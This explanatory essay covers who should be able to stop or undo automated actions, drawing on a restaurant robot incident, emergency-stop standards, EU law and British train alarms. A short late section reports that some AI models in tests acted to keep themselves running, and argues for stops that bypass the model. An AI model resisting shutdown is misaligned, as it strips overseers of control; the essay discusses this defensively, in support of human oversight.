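# Making AI actions interruptible and reversible by untrained bystanders

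## What it means to stop or undo an automated action

Automated systems increasingly act around people who have no part in running them. Delivery robots share pavements with pedestrians, a household's heating and locks may respond to one resident's phone, and software agents (programs that book, buy or send messages on someone's behalf) affect people who never gave them an instruction. An automated action is interruptible if someone can stop it while it is under way, and reversible if someone can later restore what it changed. Factories have long given trained workers a way to stop a machine, but it is much less settled whether untrained people nearby should have the same power and a way to get the results undone.

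In March 2026, news outlets reported on a humanoid robot dancing for guests at the Cupertino branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which the robot came too close to a table and began slapping its hands against it, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee struggled to pull the robot away. Two more joined in, and it kept marching in place while they held it. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) adds that one of them gripped it from behind while trying to reach its control app, and that all three had to duck repeatedly to avoid its arms. Staff finally deactivated the robot, and it froze in mid-move. An employee said the only damage was some spilled sauce. The outcome could have been worse because, as The American Bazaar pointed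 out, the restaurant serves bowls of hot soup.

Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". It said a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table than usual, and the limited space affected its movement. A restaurant employee said someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", as The Daily Beast's *Restaurant Staff Struggle to Restrain Dancing Robot Causing Dining Room Chaos* reported, quoting the Mercury News. Both accounts can be true, since the robot could have been running that routine too close to the table. Neither involves a software fault, although KTVU left that possibility open. If both are right, the robot was carrying out a command correctly in the wrong place. A self-check for faults would have found nothing wrong, so a person had to stop the robot.

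### Six steps from noticing to recovery

Intervening in an automated action takes six steps. A person has to notice that something is going wrong, decide to act, find the control, operate it, see that it worked, and recover, which means returning the machine and its surroundings to a state where everyone can carry on. If any of the first four steps fails, the machine keeps running.

The staff at Haidilao noticed the problem and acted, but none of the reports mentions a diner who tried to intervene. KTVU describes customers laughing and filming, with a slight change of mood once the robot got too near the table. Nobody seems to have asked the diners whether they saw a danger or took the clatter for part of the show.

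The reports leave unclear whether staff had trouble finding the control or operating it. SFist's *Viral video of dancing robot going nuts in restaurant was from Cupertino* (2026) describes a worker who repeatedly tried to shut the robot off through an app, which suggests the worker had found the control but could not make it work. Ngo's wording suggests the worker was still trying to open the app. Min (2026), in *Dancing robot performance goes awry, sending plates and chopsticks flying*, says only that staff appeared to be trying to control the robot with a smartphone, while The Daily Beast describes them fumbling with a remote control.

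Whether the worker was searching a phone or a remote could fully explain why the worker couldn't stop the robot quickly. The American Bazaar said the robot looked like an X2, a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer AgiBot, though nobody has confirmed this. AgiBot's *User Manual X2* shows the emergency stop button on the robot's remote control and tells users to be familiar with its location and operation, and to avoid cramped or crowded spaces. So if the robot was an X2 and the worker was searching a phone, the quickest control was on a different device. If it was another model, it may have had a button on its body that nobody pressed, or no emergency stop at all. *The robot didn't go rogue*, Boran's commentary on the case, also leaves open whether the robot had an emergency stop.

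In the meantime, the staff held on to the robot. Holding a robot limits the damage, but its motors keep running, and restraining it takes enough people with enough strength. Current humanoids weigh 66 kg on average, about as much as an adult, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE. Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* reports that the robot kept going for another minute after it hit the table.

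It was easy to see that the stop had worked, because the dancing robot froze. It would be harder to tell with a software agent that sends messages out of sight. The reports describe the robot going back to work greeting customers near the entrance, but not how staff restarted it.

Restarting some legged robots takes several steps. Rainbow Robotics' manual for its RBQ robot describes a red stop button on the robot's rear. Pressing it makes the legs resist outside motion and ignore commands, and the robot may sink to the ground under its own weight. To restart the robot, someone has to twist the button clockwise to release it, select a standing pose on a screen and work through the initialisation steps. A passer-by could press the button, but the restart requires somebody who knows the machine.

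The people wrestling with the robot in Cupertino worked in the same room as it, and at least one of them apparently had some means of controlling it. Bringing it under control still took three of them and, according to Fox Business, about a minute. A diner at the next table, with no app and no idea that a remote existed, would have been much less equipped to stop it. The staff's difficulty is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than a customer's failure would have been. Boran concludes that turning such a machine off has to be "obvious, immediate, and practiced", and should not depend on one staff member's handset. Staff can practise but customers will not, so customers depend entirely on the control being obvious and immediate. The incident does not show whether a diner would have pressed a large red button within reach.

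### Bystanders, operators and owners

Here, a bystander is a person near an automated system, or affected by it, who neither operates nor owns it and has no training on it. The operator is the person or company responsible for supervising the system, on site or remotely. The owner is the person whose account or device the system uses, or whose instructions it follows.

ISO 4448-1, a technical report on mobile robots in public areas such as pavements, introduces a "shy distance", the minimum gap that a robot should try to keep from people. Prather and Keller quote its description of those people as "inattentive, uninvolved, unprotected, and untrained bystanders". Each of these traits makes it harder to intervene. Inattentive people miss the early signs of a problem, and uninvolved people may not think it is their business to act. Untrained people do not know where the control is or what it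 will do, and unprotected people have no fence or guard to stand behind while they work it out. The shy distance addresses these problems by keeping the robot away from bystanders. At Haidilao, that protection was lost as soon as a guest asked for a closer look.

The IEEE group also suggests grading robots by the people they interact with. The scale rises from trained people to untrained people to vulnerable groups such as children, seniors and medical patients. The group also describes "mediated" surroundings, where trained and untrained people mix and the trained ones lead or supervise any interaction with the robot. A restaurant with an entertainment robot and a few staff in charge of it fits this description. But mediation only helps if the trained people can stop the machine, and in Cupertino they could do so only after a struggle.

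These labels describe a person's relation to one system at one time. A waiter who had never touched the robot's controls was closer to being a bystander than a colleague who used them daily, though both wore the same uniform. The guest who wanted the robot nearer was involved, but had no training on it and no control over it. In a home, the resident who set up the app is the owner and the babysitter is a bystander. With a software agent, the bystander may be in another city and never have been near any controls, such as a patient whose appointment disappears because someone else's assistant rearranged a calendar.

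### Stop, override, undo and compensation

A stop is any intervention that halts an action under way, whether by button, voice, gesture or software, such as pressing the red button at the foot of an escalator when a shoelace catches. An override replaces the system's action with the person's own, as when a guest turns the heating up by hand after the thermostat's schedule has turned it down. An override requires more authority than a stop, because the guest is deciding how warm the house should be, and the owner may have had reasons for the schedule.

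An undo restores the state that existed before the action, for example by recovering a deleted photograph from the trash folder. Compensation makes up for something that nobody can restore exactly. For example, a shop refunds the price of a vase it sent if the vase is broken.

People often confuse stopping, overriding, undoing and compensating for an action, partly because the same on-screen menu may offer several of them, but they have different requirements. To stop an escalator, a person needs only to judge that it should not go on, which doesn't require knowing how escalators work. An override requires a view about what should happen instead. An undo requires a record of the earlier state and permission to restore it, and how much can be recovered varies with the kind of action. Compensation requires money, or the standing to offer an apology or a correction, so it usually has to come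 from an owner or operator.

A stop also does not undo what the action has already done. If an employee had found the right button within two seconds, less sauce would have spilled, but the sauce already on the floor would have stayed there. Walking the robot back to the entrance by remote control would have been an override. Providing a clean table and fresh bowls would have been compensation. Nothing could have fully undone the spill. Physical actions usually can't be fully undone, so limiting the harm depends mostly on stopping them early.

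### What the machine does after a stop

An emergency stop is a dedicated control that halts a machine's hazardous motion and keeps it stopped until someone deliberately resets it. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, a page from the motor and drive maker Kollmorgen, describes it as the fastest possible shutdown in a dangerous situation, triggered by hand by a single person. Other stops, such as a pause button in an app, may halt the same motion without meeting that description.

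Pressing the control can stop the motors in different ways. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and wenglor's *Stop Category* explain plainly.

| Stop category | How the motion ends | Power to the motors | Suitable for stopping in danger, according to wenglor |
|---|---|---|---|
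| 0 | Uncontrolled | Cut at once | Yes |
| 1 | Controlled | Kept on while the machine comes to a halt, then cut | Yes |
| 2 | Controlled | Kept on during the halt and afterwards | No, only for a change of operating mode |

"Uncontrolled" in the first row means that the drives no longer govern the motion once their power is gone, as when someone unplugs a fan and the blades coast until friction stops them. In a category 1 stop, the drives use their remaining power to slow the machine and lose it only once the machine is still. A category 2 stop leaves the machine motionless but powered, like a car waiting at a red light with the engine running. This is presumably why wenglor rules it out for emergencies, since a motor with power can move again. Designers choose among the three categories at the design stage. Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category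 1* explains that a machine's risk assessment and functional requirements determine which of these stops it must have.

Every category of stop aims for a safe state, in which the system creates no new danger. Prather and Keller note that most safety standards contain some version of the phrase "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". For a robot arm on a fixed base, the conventional safe state is with the brakes on and the power off. The same treatment may topple a robot that needs power to balance on two legs. The Haidilao robot froze in mid-dance, which may mean that its motors still had power, but three people were holding it and the reports do not mention a stop category. Stopping software partway through a task can also cause harm. If someone halts an agent after it has cancelled an old booking but before it has made the new one, the traveller has nowhere to stay.

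A bystander who presses a stop button therefore relies on decisions that other people made long before. They cannot choose the stop category and probably cannot predict what state the machine will be in when it stops. But they can see that something is going wrong, sometimes sooner than anyone else. In Cupertino, a guest could bring the robot to the table by asking, but as far as the reports show, no guest could stop it once it was there. The employees had that power, and any override or compensation had to come from them or the company. Among bystanders, operators and owners, who should be able to stop an automated action, who should be able to override it, and who should be able to have it undone or claim compensation when it cannot be undone?

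## Should anyone nearby hold the stop, or only trained operators?

People disagree most sharply about who should be able to stop an automated system. Some think anyone nearby should be able to, while others would allow only the operator and people the operator has trained. Arguments for both views are scattered across safety standards, European laws and the remarks of people who build or write about robots, and the same person may support parts of each.

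### The case for letting anyone stop the machine

A diner can see a robot's arm swinging towards a bowl of soup before an employee across the room does, and probably before anyone watching through a camera. If the diner has to call the employee, the robot will spill the soup before anyone stops it. A button within the diner's reach would save that time.

Melonee Wise, chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, complained at a 2025 trade show that the industry lacked even "that easy big red button e-stop capability", as Tech Briefs (2025) reported. Wise also said there were no "cooperatively safe" humanoids, meaning ones that can safely share a space with people, such as bystanders, who are not handling the same object. The complaint about the button is too broad for today's machines, since AgiBot's X2 has one, but it is on a remote control, where diners would not look for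 it.

Boran, commenting on the Haidilao robot, hopes for a world "where someone can flip a killswitch when needed". Boran seems to have employees in mind, having also asked in the same piece for a big red button "that staff can hit without thinking". Wise mainly wanted to get humanoids out of fenced-off work areas. Both want a stop that is easy to find and use, which is a weaker demand than giving one to strangers.

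The argument for letting strangers use the stop depends more on consent. A factory worker beside a robot arm has had training, earns a wage and has an employer with a duty to protect them. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot has not agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the delivery, but the robot could still hit them. The argument is that people who cannot refuse a risk in advance should at least be able to stop the machine when it endangers them.

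A car normally has a driver who can hear a pedestrian shout, but a robot on the pavement may have nobody beside it. A stop button would replace the shout, which answers the objection that pedestrians also live with the risk from cars and have no button to stop them. The consent argument still supports only a stop, because a pedestrian's claim not to be hit doesn't entitle them to redirect the parcel.

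### What the rules on emergency stops require, and for whom

People who want open access can also point to factories, where emergency stops are already within easy reach. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) is the international standard for these controls. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

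Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must work at all times and override every other function without impairing protective ones, such as releasing a trapped person. Designers must also ensure that the decision to press does not "require the consideration of the resultant effects". This suits bystanders, because they don't have to work out what the machine will do next before they press.

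IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a maker of industrial switches, quotes the clauses on appearance and placement. The button must be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text or symbols. IDEC explains that speakers of different languages can then recognise it. Hand-operated devices should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. Suitable places include operator stations, entrances and exits, and anywhere else people are expected to interact with the machine. Devices must be directly accessible to "the operator and others who could need to actuate them".

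The word "others" is the best support in ISO 13850 for open access. A factory visitor who sees a worker's sleeve caught in a machine could plainly need to press the button, and nothing in the phrase excludes a diner in a restaurant either. But its examples are places such as loading zones, and IDEC explains the requirements in terms of operators and workers. A manufacturer could reasonably read the clause as covering everyone at a workplace and nobody else.

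ISO 13850 also suggests placing the stop device away from busy areas to prevent accidental presses, which makes a public stop harder to design. In a factory, a designer can put the button next to the machine but off the main walkway. A delivery robot works in foot traffic, so strangers can bump into any button they can reach. The standard allows a protective collar around the button, but only if other measures are not practicable.

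ISO 13850 also requires that when a detachable or wireless control unit has an emergency stop, at least one more must be permanently available on the machine itself. If Haidilao's robot was an X2 and its only emergency stop was on the remote, it did not meet that requirement.

The EU's binding requirements for machines come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Manufacturers will then have to provide one or more emergency stops with "clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible control devices". The stops must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. The exceptions are much the same as in ISO 13850.

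The emergency stop rule does not specify who must be able to reach the control. Elsewhere, the Machinery Regulation distinguishes operators, who install, run, clean, repair or move a machine, from "exposed persons", meaning anyone wholly or partly in a danger zone. A bystander close to a robot can be an exposed person.

Most of the requirements only protect exposed persons, but one also lets them intervene. If operators cannot check that the danger zone is empty, and the machine can start while someone is in it, the machine must give a warning before starting. Exposed persons must then have time to leave "or prevent the machinery starting up". For mobile machines, this requirement applies only to reversing.

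The regulation also treats stops differently from other controls. On a machine with several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Several people can therefore have a stop at once, even though only one can run the machine. This supports the case for open access because it shows that regulators do not regard having a stop as part of running the machine.

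But these rules cover few of the machines that bystanders meet. The European Union exempts the "travelling function" of mobile machinery from the entire section on stopping. If a delivery robot counts as machinery and has a moving arm, the emergency stop rule can apply to the arm, but the rule does not require a button to stop the robot from driving into someone. Instead, autonomous mobile machinery must work inside a protected zone, detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. The regulation excludes motor vehicles (though not machinery mounted on them) and many household appliances, so it leaves out robotaxis and much home automation.

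ISO 13850 and the Machinery Regulation also allow the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards. A company therefore could not make an unsafe delivery robot acceptable by adding a stop button and relying on pedestrians to press it.

### Does the service robot standard protect bystanders?

ISO 13482 covers robots much closer to the ones that bystanders meet. Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard argued in 2021 that the 2014 edition (EN ISO 13482:2014 in Europe) does not protect pedestrians and bystanders. That edition covers personal care robots, which assist a particular user. The user can learn how the robot behaves and where its controls are, but a pedestrian may have only a few seconds with a robot and never see it again.

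The revision, ISO's *Robotics*, widens the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use. Its listed applications include delivery, hospitality and cleaning in places such as airports and malls. In June 2026 it was still an unpublished final draft.

The contents list of the 2024 draft addresses part of the criticism, with sections on people's awareness of robots, on robot stopping and on moving a robot in an emergency. But no heading mentions bystanders or pedestrians, or shows whether a stranger must be able to reach the stop. A section on protection against unauthorised use could, depending on its wording, lead manufacturers to lock strangers out of every control, or every control except the stop. The revision covers the right robots, but the detailed clauses will determine whether bystanders have any power over them.

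### The case for keeping the stop with operators

Operators know what normal behaviour looks like. A delivery robot may wait a long time at a kerb, or back towards someone's feet to make room for a wheelchair. A stranger could take either for a fault and stop a robot that was working properly.

Such false stops can take time to clear. ISO 13850, as quoted by IDEC, requires a machine's instructions to tell people to inspect it for the cause of an emergency stop before they release the button. Someone who can do this is probably nearby in a factory, but a delivery company may have to send someone across town.

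ISO 13850 is meant to let people press an emergency stop without first weighing the effects. That works only if the machine is safe to stop at any moment, and some are not. Stopping a whole group of linked machines can create additional hazards, so the standard lets designers limit an emergency stop to one section. Robots that need power to balance are another exception, and Tech Briefs reports that a safety standard for them is in development. A robotaxi that halts on a level crossing may also be in more danger than one that carries on.

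Open controls may also invite abuse. Boran is enthusiastic about a big red button but expects customers to tease a robot and "push it into edge cases for laughs", and wants staff training to assume that they will do something stupid. Anyone willing to tease a robot would probably press its stop button for fun. Thieves would also have a motive to stop a delivery robot, since it would then be holding someone else's goods with nobody guarding them. But a thief could also tip the robot over or carry it off, so leaving out the button would not eliminate theft.

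The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires control systems, where appropriate, to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazard. Makers of mobile machinery must also prevent unauthorised use of the controls if necessary. The regulation does not specify whether these controls include the emergency stop, but locking the stop would be hard to reconcile with the rule that it must be quickly accessible.

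Operators can also argue that whoever pays for accidents should decide when the machine stops. If a stranger stops a robotaxi and another car rear-ends it, the company may be held liable for a decision it did not make.

This argument is weaker because control and liability don't always go together. An escalator's owner leaves a stop button within anyone's reach and is still responsible for the escalator. Whether robotaxi companies could accept a similar arrangement depends on how often strangers would press the button and what would happen when they did.

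The Machinery Regulation also requires autonomous mobile machinery, where relevant, to have a "supervisory function" through which a designated supervisor receives information remotely. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. These rules don't prevent a manufacturer from adding a stop for other people, but the regulation guarantees a remote stop only to the supervisor.

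### Trained overseers in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act comes closer to reserving the stop for trained people. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include AI used as a safety component in certain products and AI in a list of sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" a system's output and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. Article 14 therefore gives the same people the power to stop a system and, to some extent, to undo what it has done.

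Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use such a system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. Bystanders have no training on the system and no authority over it, so a deployer could not meet this duty by relying on them. But because the duty is a minimum, a deployer that has trained its overseers could still give everyone else a stop button.

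Neither article applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I.

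European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, confirms both dates. It also reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then. Companies therefore had no harmonised standard showing how to meet Article 14.

Robots are a special case because the Omnibus moved machinery to a part of Annex I where neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the list of AI Act provisions that these requirements must reflect. The list includes the section containing Article 14 but leaves out Article 26.

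Manufacturers of machines with high-risk AI can therefore expect to be required to provide for human oversight, probably including a stop. A restaurant or delivery company that runs such a machine will not have a direct duty under Article 26 to assign that oversight to trained people. The two articles usually won't affect personal booking or shopping assistants either, since these would rarely count as high-risk. In many situations where bystanders encounter automation, then, the AI Act will not determine who holds the stop.

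### Where the two sides expect different facts

Evidence cannot settle whether people who never accepted a risk have a right to halt it. Someone could believe they have that right even if bystanders would seldom press the button in time. Most of the other arguments depend on facts, often several at once. For example, even a safe stop does little good if bystanders cannot find it, and using it makes things worse if the robot then falls on someone.

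| Question | What supporters of open access expect | What supporters of operator control expect |
|---|---|---|
| Can strangers stop an unfamiliar machine in time? | Yes, if the control is obvious and within reach | Too few will notice the danger, decide to act and find the control |
| How often would they misuse the control? | Seldom enough for companies to bear the cost | Often enough to disrupt the service or encourage theft |
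| Is stopping safe? | Usually, and designers can make it safer | Not always, especially in traffic or for robots that balance |
| Are remote staff fast enough? | No, because the harm may be over in seconds | Yes, for most problems, and they understand the machine |
| Whose wish counts when people share a space? | Following only the owner's wishes will often harm others | Serious clashes are rare, and the owner can settle them |
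| What can people undo afterwards? | Too little, so an early stop matters | Enough for the owner or operator to put most mistakes right |

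## A middle view: anyone may stop, only the operator may restart

On a middle view, anyone nearby may pause a machine or call for help, but only the operator may restart or steer it, and only the operator or owner may undo its actions. A pedestrian could stop a delivery robot rolling towards a pushchair, but could not send it down another street or open its lid.

Stopping and restarting a robot require different knowledge. The pedestrian can see the pushchair but cannot tell whether a sensor has failed, so they cannot reliably judge whether the robot is fit to move again. A stranger who stops a robot needlessly usually causes a delay, but one who restarts it too soon may cause it to hit the person for whom somebody else stopped it, such as a child reaching underneath for a ball. Letting only the operator restart the robot therefore protects bystanders from each other as well as protecting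 the company.

This division is easier to find in equipment than in writing about robots. Rainbow Robotics' legged robot, for example, has an exposed stop button and a complicated restart. Autometers, which makes train equipment, describes a large red alarm button that any passenger can push and that stays latched until someone turns a square carriage key in it. Software agents could work similarly. If someone else's assistant moved a patient's appointment, the patient could put the change on hold, and the clinic or the assistant's owner would decide what to do next.

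### How British trains divide the power

In 1868 Parliament required trains to give passengers a way to communicate with the crew if they ran more than 20 miles without stopping. At first this was a cord that ran outside the carriages to a bell on the locomotive. After another law made automatic brakes compulsory in 1889, railways connected the cord to the brakes so that passengers could stop the train by pulling it. On most British trains built since the 1980s, the driver can hold the brakes off and choose where to stop.

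RAIB's *Person trapped in doors and pulled along platform at King’s Cross station* (2012), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, explains that some trains have an override so that the driver can avoid stopping in places such as tunnels, where it is hard to get help to passengers. RSSB's *Preparation and movement of trains* (2026), part of the rule book for train crews, adds viaducts to the list. If the alarm does not apply the emergency brake automatically, the crew should speak to whoever set it off, if they can, and then decide whether and where to stop. They must stop immediately if they have reason to think the train is in danger, or if the alarm goes off as the train is leaving a station.

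The UK's technical specification for passenger trains, *NTSN Rolling Stock Locomotive and Passenger* (2025), builds similar rules into the equipment.

| Situation | What the alarm does | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| At a platform or just leaving one | Applies the brakes at once | Release them only after the train has stopped |
| Elsewhere, and the driver acknowledges the alarm within about 10 seconds | Alerts the driver | Keep going and choose where to stop |
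| Elsewhere, and the driver does not respond | Starts braking after about 10 seconds | Override the braking at any time |

Once a passenger sets off the alarm, only the crew can reset it, and RSSB requires them to do so before the train restarts. If the alarm system breaks down or staff switch it off, pulling the alarm must apply the brakes directly, without the 10-second wait.

Passengers, unlike pedestrians, chose to board. But most are also untrained, so the alarm has to work for someone who has never touched it.

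### When a request to stop is too weak

Supporters of open access can object that an operator who is allowed to refuse a stop will sometimes refuse wrongly. This happened at King's Cross in October 2011, when a train's doors closed on a woman's fingers and the train pulled her about 20 metres along the platform. A member of station staff saw it but had no way to stop the train. A passenger near the door pulled the alarm about nine seconds after the train began to move. The driver overrode the alarm 3.5 seconds later and continued for about four minutes to the next station.

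The driver knew less than the passenger. Nothing in the cab showed where the alarm had come from, and the driver assumed the trouble was inside the train. Stopping would also have delayed evening services and left the train standing across a set of points. Overriding the alarm broke the rule book, but the train company found that a significant number of its drivers would have done the same. The override did the woman no harm because she had freed her fingers shortly before, but RAIB noted that it could have led to worse injuries if she had still been caught.

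The 2025 specification takes this decision away from drivers at platforms, but only until part of the train has left the platform. The front of the King's Cross train was already past that point, so even if the train had met the specification, the passenger's alarm might only have alerted the driver, who would still have decided whether to stop.

An operator may also be unable to respond. In September 2015 a German regional train ran through three stations where it should have stopped, though nobody was hurt. *Störung durch betriebliche Fehlhandlung, 12.09.2015, Hoffenheim* (Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, 2021), the federal rail accident investigator's report, concluded that the driver was partly incapacitated. Passengers pulled several emergency brakes without effect, because away from a platform the handles on that class of train only alerted the driver. The signallers noticed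 nothing, since the train was passing its signals correctly.

The 10-second timer in the British specification is one reply to this objection, because it makes stopping the default. It would work if the driver were unconscious, but it might not have worked in Germany, where a confused driver could have acknowledged the alarm and carried on.

Most robots would do better to stop first and let the operator decide what to do next. Train drivers have discretion over when to stop because a stopped train can be hard to reach and hard to leave, which is seldom true of a delivery robot on a pavement. Waiting is also riskier when the danger is close. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h travels about 17 metres in 10 seconds, and a robot's arm can hit someone in less than one second. The train alarm is therefore a good model for how to divide authority, but not for how quickly a robot should stop. Robotaxis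 and robots that need power to balance are harder cases.

Even an immediate stop may not be enough to help someone the machine has already caught. RAIB's *Ealing Broadway* (2026) describes a passenger whose hand was stuck in a train's doors in November 2024. The train dragged them about 12 metres before another passenger and a member of staff pulled them free. If only the operator may move a stopped robot, a person pinned under it could wait a long time to be freed.

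Train passengers can get out without restarting the train. Each door must have an emergency opening device that works below 10 km/h. Manufacturers may let it work at any speed if operating it takes at least two actions. A robot could have a similar release that lets people move its joints by hand while the motors stay off. This would change some machines, such as Rainbow's robot, whose legs resist being moved after someone presses the stop.

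### Two buttons on a cleaning robot

Whiz, SoftBank's industrial robot vacuum cleaner, has separate buttons for pausing and for emergencies. SoftBank Robotics' *How do I stop the Machine in an emergency?* tells users to interrupt ordinary cleaning with the start/stop button and to save the emergency stop for events such as smoke, strange smells, a malfunction or an evacuation of the building.

Pressing the emergency stop halts the machine without turning off its power. It also sends an alert to a pager, so the person who pressed the button doesn't need to know whom to call. According to SoftBank's *Notification Pager Functions & Usage*, the pager sounds and vibrates for 15 seconds, pauses for 5, and repeats this for 10 minutes.

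SoftBank wrote these instructions for the people who run the robot, but a visitor could press the emergency stop just as easily. The visitor would also have a similar reason to press it, since SoftBank's user manual prioritizes the safety of pedestrians and others nearby.

Whiz does less to keep the restart with the operator. To release the emergency stop, someone checks the robot and the area around it, turns the button to the right until it springs up, and presses start/stop. The instructions mention no key or PIN, so whoever stopped the robot could probably restart it. The pause button has the same weakness because it also starts the machine. That may be acceptable for a vacuum cleaner, but on a robot with a strong arm, a bystander's button should only stop the robot, and releasing the stop should require a key or the operator's approval.

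### Designing a control for bystanders

People need to see the control from wherever they meet the machine. The train specification requires an alarm in every compartment and entrance area, so passengers don't have to search the train for one. A delivery robot would need buttons on more than one side if people can approach it from any direction. Owners also have to keep the buttons clear. SoftBank Robotics' *FAQ & Troubleshooting* (2021) warns against putting objects on the cleaning robot because they may get in the way of the emergency stop.

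Any separate button for pausing or calling for help should not look like the emergency stop. Since the emergency stop is plain red, the other button could have a different colour and a symbol, which designers would have to test on strangers. Setting the buttons into the body would prevent some accidental presses, which were a problem with the robots at Expo.02, a Swiss national exhibition.

A robot could also respond to a shout of "stop" or a raised palm, so that people too far away to press its button could still stop it. American railways have long used a similar signal, in which sweeping a hand from side to side across the track means stop, and drivers learn to treat any urgent waving near the line as a possible warning. However, the robot's software would miss some shouts in a noisy street and react to others that had nothing to do with it. Speech and gesture should therefore supplement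 the button, and a mistaken "stop" should cause only a pause that is easy to clear.

The machine then has to reach a safe state. A floor cleaner can stand still, but a robot carrying hot soup may need to keep its tray level while it slows down.

The person also needs to know that the stop has worked. On trains where the driver is the only staff member on board, the device for contacting the crew must light up and make a sound when someone uses it. When the driver acknowledges an alarm, the passenger must also be able to perceive this at the place where the alarm was set off. The passenger then knows that the device works and that someone is aware of the problem. Without such signals, people may keep pressing, or try to restrain the machine as the staff at Haidilao did. A light and a tone would also help people nearby understand what has happened. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026) note in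 *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* that robots' abrupt stops have startled passers-by into taking evasive action.

The alert to the operator should include the robot's location, which button the person pressed and, if possible, a view of the scene. The King's Cross driver had none of this information about the alarm. A voice link also helps. The train specification requires one between the cab and the site of the alarm if the driver is the only staff member on board. The operator need not be on the vehicle, and BSI's *Railway applications. Passenger alarm system. System requirements for urban rail* covers alarms that go to either the driver or an operations control centre. Liang and colleagues also advise research teams to give the public a way to contact them, and to decide who will handle the robot on site and how they should respond when something goes wrong.

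An automatic record should show when someone pressed the control, what the machine was doing and how the operator responded. The German case shows why this should not depend on the operator's word. When a dispatcher asked about the train's 12-minute delay, the driver said passengers had pulled the emergency brake without justification, and the dispatcher logged the delay as outside interference. Without the later investigation, a reasonable attempt to stop the train would have stayed on record as misuse. A company that relied on such records would overestimate how often strangers make false stops, and might therefore remove the button.

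The last part of the design is a rule for restarting. When an accident or another exceptional cause has stopped a train, RSSB forbids the driver to restart until the guard gives a signal or, if there is no guard, until the driver has made sure that it is safe. Before restarting a robot, the operator should confirm that nobody is touching it or underneath it and find out why the person stopped it. A remote operator with a clear view might do this after a pause, but after an emergency stop someone should normally go to the machine, because a camera may not show a damaged wheel or a trapped hand. Releasing the button should not restart the machine. Whiz, for example, resumes cleaning only after a further press.

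### Access for children and disabled people

A button at 1.7 metres, the upper limit in ISO 13850, is out of reach for young children and many wheelchair users. Lowering it to 0.6 metres would help them, but would also let toddlers press it for fun. Wheelchair users may also be unable to get close to a robot that has stopped across a narrow pavement, so they especially need the spoken or gestured stop.

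Someone who cannot see a red button on a yellow background needs another way to find it. The train specification requires tactile as well as visual symbols on the device for contacting the crew. Touch works well on a train because the device stays in one place, but a blind pedestrian would have to find the button on a moving robot. A robot that makes a sound as it approaches and responds to the spoken word "stop" would serve them better. Deaf people need a light to confirm the stop and text on a screen in place of the operator's voice. Someone who can neither speak clearly nor raise an arm may still need a button. Liang and colleagues suggest adjustable volume and visuals that people can read in bright light, both of which would make the confirmation easier to notice.

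Making a control easier to reach can also cause more false stops. In the accessible toilets on some modern British trains, passengers have mistaken the alarm for the door or flush control. On some of these trains, the toilet alarm alerts the crew but does not apply the brakes, which limits the effects of a mistake. This is reasonable because the person in the toilet can seldom see a danger that requires the train to stop. It would be a poor solution for a robot, because the person pressing the button may be the one it is about to hit.

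### Keeping the stop outside the AI model

In tests, some AI models have acted to keep themselves running. A stop that works by sending the model an instruction can fail if the model doesn't follow it or the software crashes. The emergency stop should therefore act on the motors through a separate circuit. To stop a software agent, the bank or email service should likewise cut off the agent's access to the account without relying on the agent.

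A railway incident shows the value of a separate route for stopping. *Loss of brake control on a sleeper train approaching Edinburgh* (2020) describes a train that its driver could not stop at Edinburgh Waverley station because a closed valve had cut off the coaches' brakes from the locomotive. The train stopped about 650 metres beyond its intended position, after the train manager pressed an emergency button in a coach. The manager was trained, but the button worked because it did not rely on the connection that had failed.

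Complete independence is harder for machines that need control while they stop. A two-legged robot may need software to sit it down before it loses power. That software can be separate from the AI model and much simpler, so engineers can test it more thoroughly. Spoken and gestured stops will usually need some form of AI to recognise them, which is another reason to keep the button.

### Strangers can still disrupt the service

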